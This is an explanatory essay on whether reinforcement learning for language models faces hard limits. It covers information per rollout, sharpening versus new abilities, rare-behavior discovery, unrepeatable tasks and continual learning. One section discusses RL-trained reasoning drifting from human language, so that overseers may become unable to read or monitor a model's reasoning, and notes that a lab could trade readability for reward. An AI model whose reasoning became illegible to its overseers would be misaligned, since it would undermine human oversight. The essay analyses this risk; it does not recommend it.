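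A different run could have solved some of the unsolved problems, since longer answers and a larger model both raised the ceiling. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five models with up to 70 billion parameters and also found that larger models could solve harder problems. It compared models of different sizes, so it doesn't show that more RL on the same model would have the same effect.

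New training tasks may also help. Khatri and colleagues reused one set of problems, whereas Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes RL on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. A laboratory that adds harder tasks as its policy improves isn't following a single S-curve, because each curve describes a fixed set of problems. MAI-Thinking-1's developers also raised the limit on answer length during training, one of the changes that lifted ScaleRL's ceiling.

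A rising score doesn't guarantee progress on harder problems. In ScaleRL runs with small batches, the pass rate on held-out training problems kept improving after scores on separate benchmarks had stagnated. Ring-Zero's single-answer accuracy kept rising after its pass@1024 had levelled off.

The chess experiments show RL's effect on hard problems more directly, because Shen and colleagues could see the probability the model assigned to each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted correct moves with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked first. More RL can therefore help the model solve some hard problems while increasing the probability it assigns to wrong answers on others.

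## Which arguments say there is a limit that engineering cannot remove?

In a December 2026 lecture, Lambert treats frontier RL as mostly a matter of engineering, stability and throughput. Most of the lecture covers asynchronous systems, the mismatch between sampler and trainer, and corrections such as score centering. Long, healthy runs such as Beam's support this view, and labs now train agents in about a million environments.

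Lambert adds that RL also needs a good starting point and a good learning signal, which comes mostly from preparing data. Lambert calls *mid-training* crucial to scaling RL well. In this stage, between pretraining and RL, the model trains on high-quality text and worked reasoning.

Most arguments for a limit that engineering cannot remove are about the training signal, the model that training starts from, or the supply of tasks, so they would apply equally to a run that never collapsed. The exception is the argument about learning after release, where instability is a large part of the problem.

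### One bit per rollout

Toby Ord compares pretraining and RL by the information they provide, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, each token of text is news to the model. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that it gets about 3 bits per token. In RL, the model writes the rollout itself and learns only the grade. If the chance of passing is p, a pass-or-fail grade carries on average

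H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 1 bit, while 10,000 tokens of pretraining text provide about 30,000. For an agent rollout of a million tokens, the ratio is about three million to one.

By this count, R1-Zero's whole run of about 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining gets that much from about 1.8 million tokens, or roughly a dozen novels.

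Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in an earlier essay that rollouts provide even less information at the start of training. If it takes as much compute to get from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 as from there to 1 in 1,000, the run spends most of its compute at pass rates where a rollout provides almost no information. At 1 in 10,000, the grade carries about 0.0015 bits.

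Ord notes that the count of bits is an upper limit on what a model could learn, and that a model may not use everything pretraining offers. He adds that partial credit could raise the limit for RL, and that some bits are worth more than others, since a grade is always relevant to the task while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, develops this last point into a full reply in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Millidge argues that pretraining provides many bits about the wrong goal, because most of them help to predict incidental words and are noise for the task. RL provides very few bits, but they are all about success.

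As evidence, Millidge points out that RL works better than repeatedly training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts. Imitation gets a signal from every token, so it should work better if the number of bits were all that mattered. Millidge gives no figures for this comparison and calls the essay speculative.

So few bits might be enough when the model already has a approach that works. Suppose it has 1,000 ways to approach a kind of problem, and only one works. Identifying that one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Teaching the model an unfamiliar 1,000-token procedure would take about 3,000 bits, at Ord's rate of 3 per token. RL can therefore be very efficient at selecting an approach the model already has, yet impractical for teaching it a long new procedure.

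Millidge accepts this limit. He argues that RL couldn't teach a model language from scratch and works only on tasks within a few bits of what the model can already do. Mid-training has to bring the model into that range first.

Millidge repeated the argument in September 2026 in a discussion with John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. Patel (2026) published the discussion as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese-language report on it, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that mid-training already takes a model about 80% of the way to the final RL checkpoint. O'Neill said that RL changes the weights very little, which preserves the model's other abilities but also limits how much new knowledge it can add.

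Ord and Millidge disagree less than it first seems, because both expect RL to do well at narrow tasks. Ord guesses that the shortage of information will make the gains less broad, with fewer of the surprising new abilities that came with each larger pretrained model. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which fits this guess. But laboratories also chose to train most heavily on those subjects, so the finding doesn't show that RL can't broaden a model's abilities. Schulman noted in the discussion that training on checkable tasks has also improved models on tasks that are harder to check, which nobody had a good reason to expect.

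Developers can also get more than one bit of information from a rollout. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a software agent compare pairs of its own rollouts that got the same test result on the same task. Rollouts with better debugging earned a bonus too small to rank a failure above a pass. This improved 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on two software repair benchmarks. However, the bonus comes from the model's own judgment, so it mostly helps the trainer use information already in the model.

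More stable training wouldn't increase the information in each grade. Sparse rewards contribute to instability by adding noise to the gradient. Larger batches can reduce that noise, but a long task still needs just as many tokens before the model receives a grade.

### Does RL only sharpen what a model can already do?

If RL mostly selects among behaviors the base model already has, it may never let a model solve problems that the base model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Researchers test this by comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after RL.

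Suppose the base model solves problem A 50% of the time and problem B 5% of the time. After RL, it solves A 95% of the time and B never. The average score on the first try has risen from 27.5% to 47.5%. But with 64 tries, the base model solves A almost always and B at least once 96% of the time, so its average is 98%, while the trained model's is 50%. This rise in the first-try score with a fall in the many-try score is called *sharpening*.

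Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that models trained with RLVR stay within the limits of their base models. The trained models did better than their base models when given a few attempts per problem, but lost this advantage when given many. Yue and colleagues suggested that the training methods of the time explored too little, or lacked the repeated interaction that could produce new experience. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training made open models more consistent on agent tasks but narrowed the range of tasks they could solve at all.

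Even training on wrong answers can produce a large gain on the first try. A control experiment in *Steepest Paths First* (2026) rewarded whatever answer the model gave most often, right or wrong. After step 40, the model was still 16.9 points ahead of the base model on the first try but had fallen 4.9 points behind with 32 tries.

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) measured which errors RL removes. Fan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 150 steps and had it write 16 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The table divides the model's errors into four kinds. *Temperature* is a sampling setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

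| Kind of error | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| A lower temperature removes it | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| A majority vote removes it | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| The correct answer appears, but a wrong one is more common | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| No correct answer in 16 tries | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| All errors | 61.2% | 48.6% |

All of the improvement came from removing errors that changing the temperature or taking a vote could have removed without any training. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

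Fan traces this to the goal of maximizing first-try accuracy. Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a. Then

first-try accuracy = ½ · Brier score + ½ · Σ q(a)²

The Brier score measures how well the model's probabilities predict the correct answer. The second term is half the chance that two tries give the same answer. This term rises whenever the model becomes more certain, even of a wrong answer.

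For example, suppose a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart. The usual method is right for 70% of the problems, and another method is right for the other 30%. The Brier score is highest if the model uses the two methods 70% and 30% of the time. Its first-try accuracy is then 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, and its accuracy with 16 tries (pass@16) is 99.9%. Always using the usual method maximizes first-try accuracy at 70%, but pass@16 also falls to 70%. The model then never solves the other 30%, so it has no correct solutions to those problems to learn from if it later becomes able to tell the two kinds apart.

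Fan's remedy is to train mostly on the Brier score and restore the second term near the end. In a simulation, this raised pass@16 from 86.6% to 97.8%. It can't help with problems that the model never solves. Fan thinks those need another model's solutions or an outside search.

### When RL does find something new

RL doesn't always narrow what a model can do. ProRL is the best-known example, because its long runs kept improving pass@16 along with first-try accuracy. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes ProRL's models as developing new behavior when they trained on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning task. Ring-Zero's pass@1024 also rose early in training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL can both narrow and widen a model's abilities, at different stages.

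Much of the outcome seems to depend on the base model. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which RL taught a model to combine skills it had only seen separately, and the model could then use these combinations elsewhere. Applying RL directly to a pretrained checkpoint could also improve results at high k, even where the usual order of imitation and then RL only sharpened the model. Work summarized in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found real gains when pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were hard but not out of reach.

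Pass@k at very large k can also exaggerate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right. If a base model catches up only after a thousand tries, some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how rare a behavior can be before RL fails to learn it. The researchers trained tiny language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If a reliable kind of key fails twice, the best choice is to switch to the hammer. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed that switch.

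When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 RL runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL cut the small probability that the model had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. With four or eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level, so the failure there was not a hard limit.

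What mattered was the number of groups in which at least one rollout used the hammer and won. About 35 such groups, counted in advance from the base model's probabilities, gave a run an even chance of learning the switch. About 80 gave it a 90% chance. The learning rate, optimizer and model size changed these thresholds, so 35 isn't a constant for all models. The same reasoning still gives a sense of the cost. With groups of 16, getting 35 successful groups takes:

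| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 3,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 in a million | 35 million |
| 1 in a billion | 35 billion |

Beam's run had over 100 million rollouts, so the largest runs can sample a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout, but a one-in-a-billion behavior is too rare. The number of rollouts needed to find a behavior rises in proportion to its rarity, so the difference between sharpening old abilities and creating new ones is one of degree.

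The number of rollouts needed can still make learning impractical. If a solution needs five unfamiliar steps, each with a 1% chance, the model gets all five right once in ten billion tries. Getting 35 successful groups would then take about 350 billion rollouts. If easier tasks let the model practice each step separately, each step would take only about 3,800 rollouts. This may explain why RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has in new ways, but seems to fail when those skills are missing.

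The puzzle experiments also show that what a model learns about one kind of obstacle can spread to others. In most runs, the policy learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching on that kind rose by 93 percentage points. The policy had learned a general habit of trying something else after a failure.

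Some of the limit comes from the training objective and is easy to change. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) points out that the usual KL penalty discourages the policy from adopting answers that the reference model almost never gives. Suppose the reference gives a correct solution a probability of one in a trillion, and the policy raises it to 50%. The divergence is then about 13. With β at 0.04, the penalty is about 0.52, which is more than the 0.5 gained in reward. The paper reverses the two models in the divergence, which lowers it to about 0.69 in this example and the penalty to about 0.03. The policy can then keep a rare solution, but it still has to find that solution first.

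A single run may reach a limit that a series of runs can pass, because later runs can reuse what earlier ones discovered. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) divides RL into two tasks, finding a better source of training data and learning from that data, and argues that the data can stay useful long after the run. Microsoft used the same idea in its restarts, training a fresh copy of the model on rollouts from an earlier run.

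Sharpening would continue even in a stable run because it results from rewarding first-try accuracy. It overlaps with instability only where falling entropy stops the policy from exploring.

### Must the reasoning become unreadable?

RLVR rewards only the final answer, not how the reasoning reads. Sullivan and Koller ask whether this makes the reasoning drift away from human language, and whether developers can prevent that without losing performance. If they can't, people may become unable to monitor a model's reasoning as the model improves.

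They define language drift as

LD(π) = E[KL(P_human ‖ π)]

where the average is over prompts, and P_human and π are the probabilities that people and the model give to each combination of reasoning and answer. Their proofs make a few assumptions. The reward is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for anything else. Texts have a limited length, and people give every possible text some probability, however small. The training data must also favor some answers over others.

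Under these assumptions, a reinforcement learning run can drift without limit while its reward keeps rising. Drift is limited when a model learns by imitating a fixed set of texts, because drifting too far would make it worse at predicting them. One theorem is that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward.

The proof relies on the mistakes people make. The policy with the highest reward always gives the most likely answer. People sometimes give other answers, so the divergence between people and this policy is infinite. A policy with limited divergence from people has to make at least a few of the same mistakes, which lowers its reward somewhat.

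Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes its reasoning exactly as people do. Only its final answers differ:

| Model's error rate | Drift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 |

Drift grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero, even though the wording of the reasoning stays the same. So the theorem doesn't show that better reasoning has to be harder to read. Limiting drift can also reduce accuracy very little. In this example, a limit of 0.37 lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

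Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but say it still counts. They argue that if a model kept the usual human reasoning but gave the right answer to a problem people get wrong, it would be using the words in that reasoning with a different meaning. But the model could instead write a correct plain-English argument that people seldom think of. The formula would count this as drift because people seldom write it, even though anyone could read it.

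Their experiments give better evidence about legibility. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, by RL and by imitation, with five random seeds each. Without seeing the question, three other small models then read part of the reasoning and guessed the answer it was leading to. Reasoning from the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after RL than after imitation, but there was almost no difference for Qwen.

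Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama rose from about 8% to 23%. This fits the researchers' idea that drift comes with learning new behavior. However, the comparison covers only three models, and the imitation-trained models had the advantage of learning from human-written solutions. In the Llama and Gemma families, models trained by RL with different seeds were also worse at following each other's reasoning, so each run seems to have drifted in a different direction.

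Nobody has tested the theorem about reward directly, and Sullivan and Koller say they don't know how steep the tradeoff is in practice. Some signs suggest the tradeoff is real. DeepSeek's penalty for mixing languages made R1-Zero's style of reasoning easier to read but hurt performance. Stable training doesn't remove the tradeoff, since a run can drift smoothly. But the tradeoff only limits how readable the reasoning can stay, and a laboratory willing to give up readability could go on raising the reward.

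### Tasks that can't be repeated

In June 2026, Patel argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that RL tasks must be "grindable" as well as checkable. A task is grindable if a laboratory can run it thousands of times from the same starting point.

Programming meets this condition. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a project and ask each to add the same feature. Developers can also easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, but the site will block a thousand agents that all try to do it. Patel thinks this partly explains why agents improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but that takes a lot of work.

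Some tasks take place in environments that cannot be copied and rerun from an earlier point. A company may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can restart the market to see whether a different decision in the third month would have helped. If a business takes two years to give a result, 100 successive model updates that each wait for a new result would take 200 years, however many businesses run in parallel. Court cases and election campaigns have the same problem.

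Laboratories are betting they can avoid this limit by training on so many repeatable tasks that the skills carry over to other tasks. This is expensive. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. In another June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel wrote that each skill requires at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading rules.

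How well skills learned in training environments carry over to real work is an open question. Millidge guessed that a lasting gap between the two could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036, but he thought such a gap unlikely because RL already generalizes to some extent. AI can also reduce the cost of environments, since a model that programs well can build copies of websites for training the next model.

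Patel's own solution is to learn from real work without a checking program. A model that has spent a week on a project has information that a fresh copy lacks. *On-policy self-distillation* trains the fresh copy to make the same predictions as the experienced one. This gives a signal at every token and needs no reward, but the fresh copy can learn only what the experienced copy worked out during the project.

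This argument has little to do with instability, because even training that never crashes can't repeat a task that happens only once. The limit also depends on the training method, since a learner that needed as few examples as a person does wouldn't have to repeat tasks many times.

### Learning that stops at release

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and Khurram Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, make a broader criticism in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They point out that a language model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. The model can take notes or read a longer context, but it doesn't form new concepts in its weights as it did in training.

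Sutton and Javed's main premise is the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any mind or simulator, partly because it contains many other minds. Any model of the world is therefore a rough approximation, and an agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because it prepares a model for a much smaller world than the real one. Javed adds that people still have to decide which simulations are worth building, so human expertise limits the approach.

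Sutton wants agents to learn from experience all the time and objects to stopping, so his argument isn't against RL. Patel describes the usual reply, that a model with a context long enough to hold months of experience wouldn't need new weights.

Stability becomes a central problem for a model that keeps learning. If it updates all its weights on one new example, it may damage much of what it knew, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Companies avoid this by combining data from many users into large batches, but a model trained this way can't learn one user's particular needs. According to O'Neill, both imitation and on-policy distillation cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. RL causes less forgetting, but it also adds less knowledge.

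Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure gives every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when the model trains on something new. It also keeps adding new random units, because ordinary training uses up the variety that the network started with. Javed says that a laboratory would have to train a new language model from scratch to use these methods, rather than apply them to an existing one. Nobody has yet shown that this works at that scale. Millidge is more cautious and expects a model that trains indefinitely on the same base to level off, which is why laboratories keep training new base models.

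### How the arguments fare against recent progress

Progress has sped up, whereas it should have slowed if any of these limits were already binding. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2026, time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

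These figures don't isolate the effect of RL, because over the same period laboratories also improved pretraining and mid-training, let models think for longer, and built better tools for agents. The figures also come mostly from software tasks, which are easy to check and repeat. They are strong evidence against the idea that sparse rewards limit RL-trained models to short tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether such models can run a business or learn on the job.

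*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes a similar case in mathematics, in which AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in 88 hours. However much RL contributed, the result shows that a model can produce something its human-written training text didn't contain. This doesn't refute the sharpening argument, because a model that makes a huge number of attempts and can check each one may find a proof that it would almost never produce on the first try.

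The essay also shows a change in Patel's view. In June, he had stressed how many skills models couldn't practice through RL. By November, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI can repeat AI research tasks and check the results. Researchers can test a new training method by running it and measuring the result. If RL makes models good enough at AI research, they could find the learning methods that current RL lacks.

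O'Neill is less sure. In the September discussion, he said that the next advance might need a new idea as different from current methods as RL was from pretraining. Models trained to improve an already chosen score may not find it. Researchers had that kind of idea when they chose to train models to predict the next word of huge amounts of text instead of training agents on games, and it came from human intuition about what was worth optimizing.
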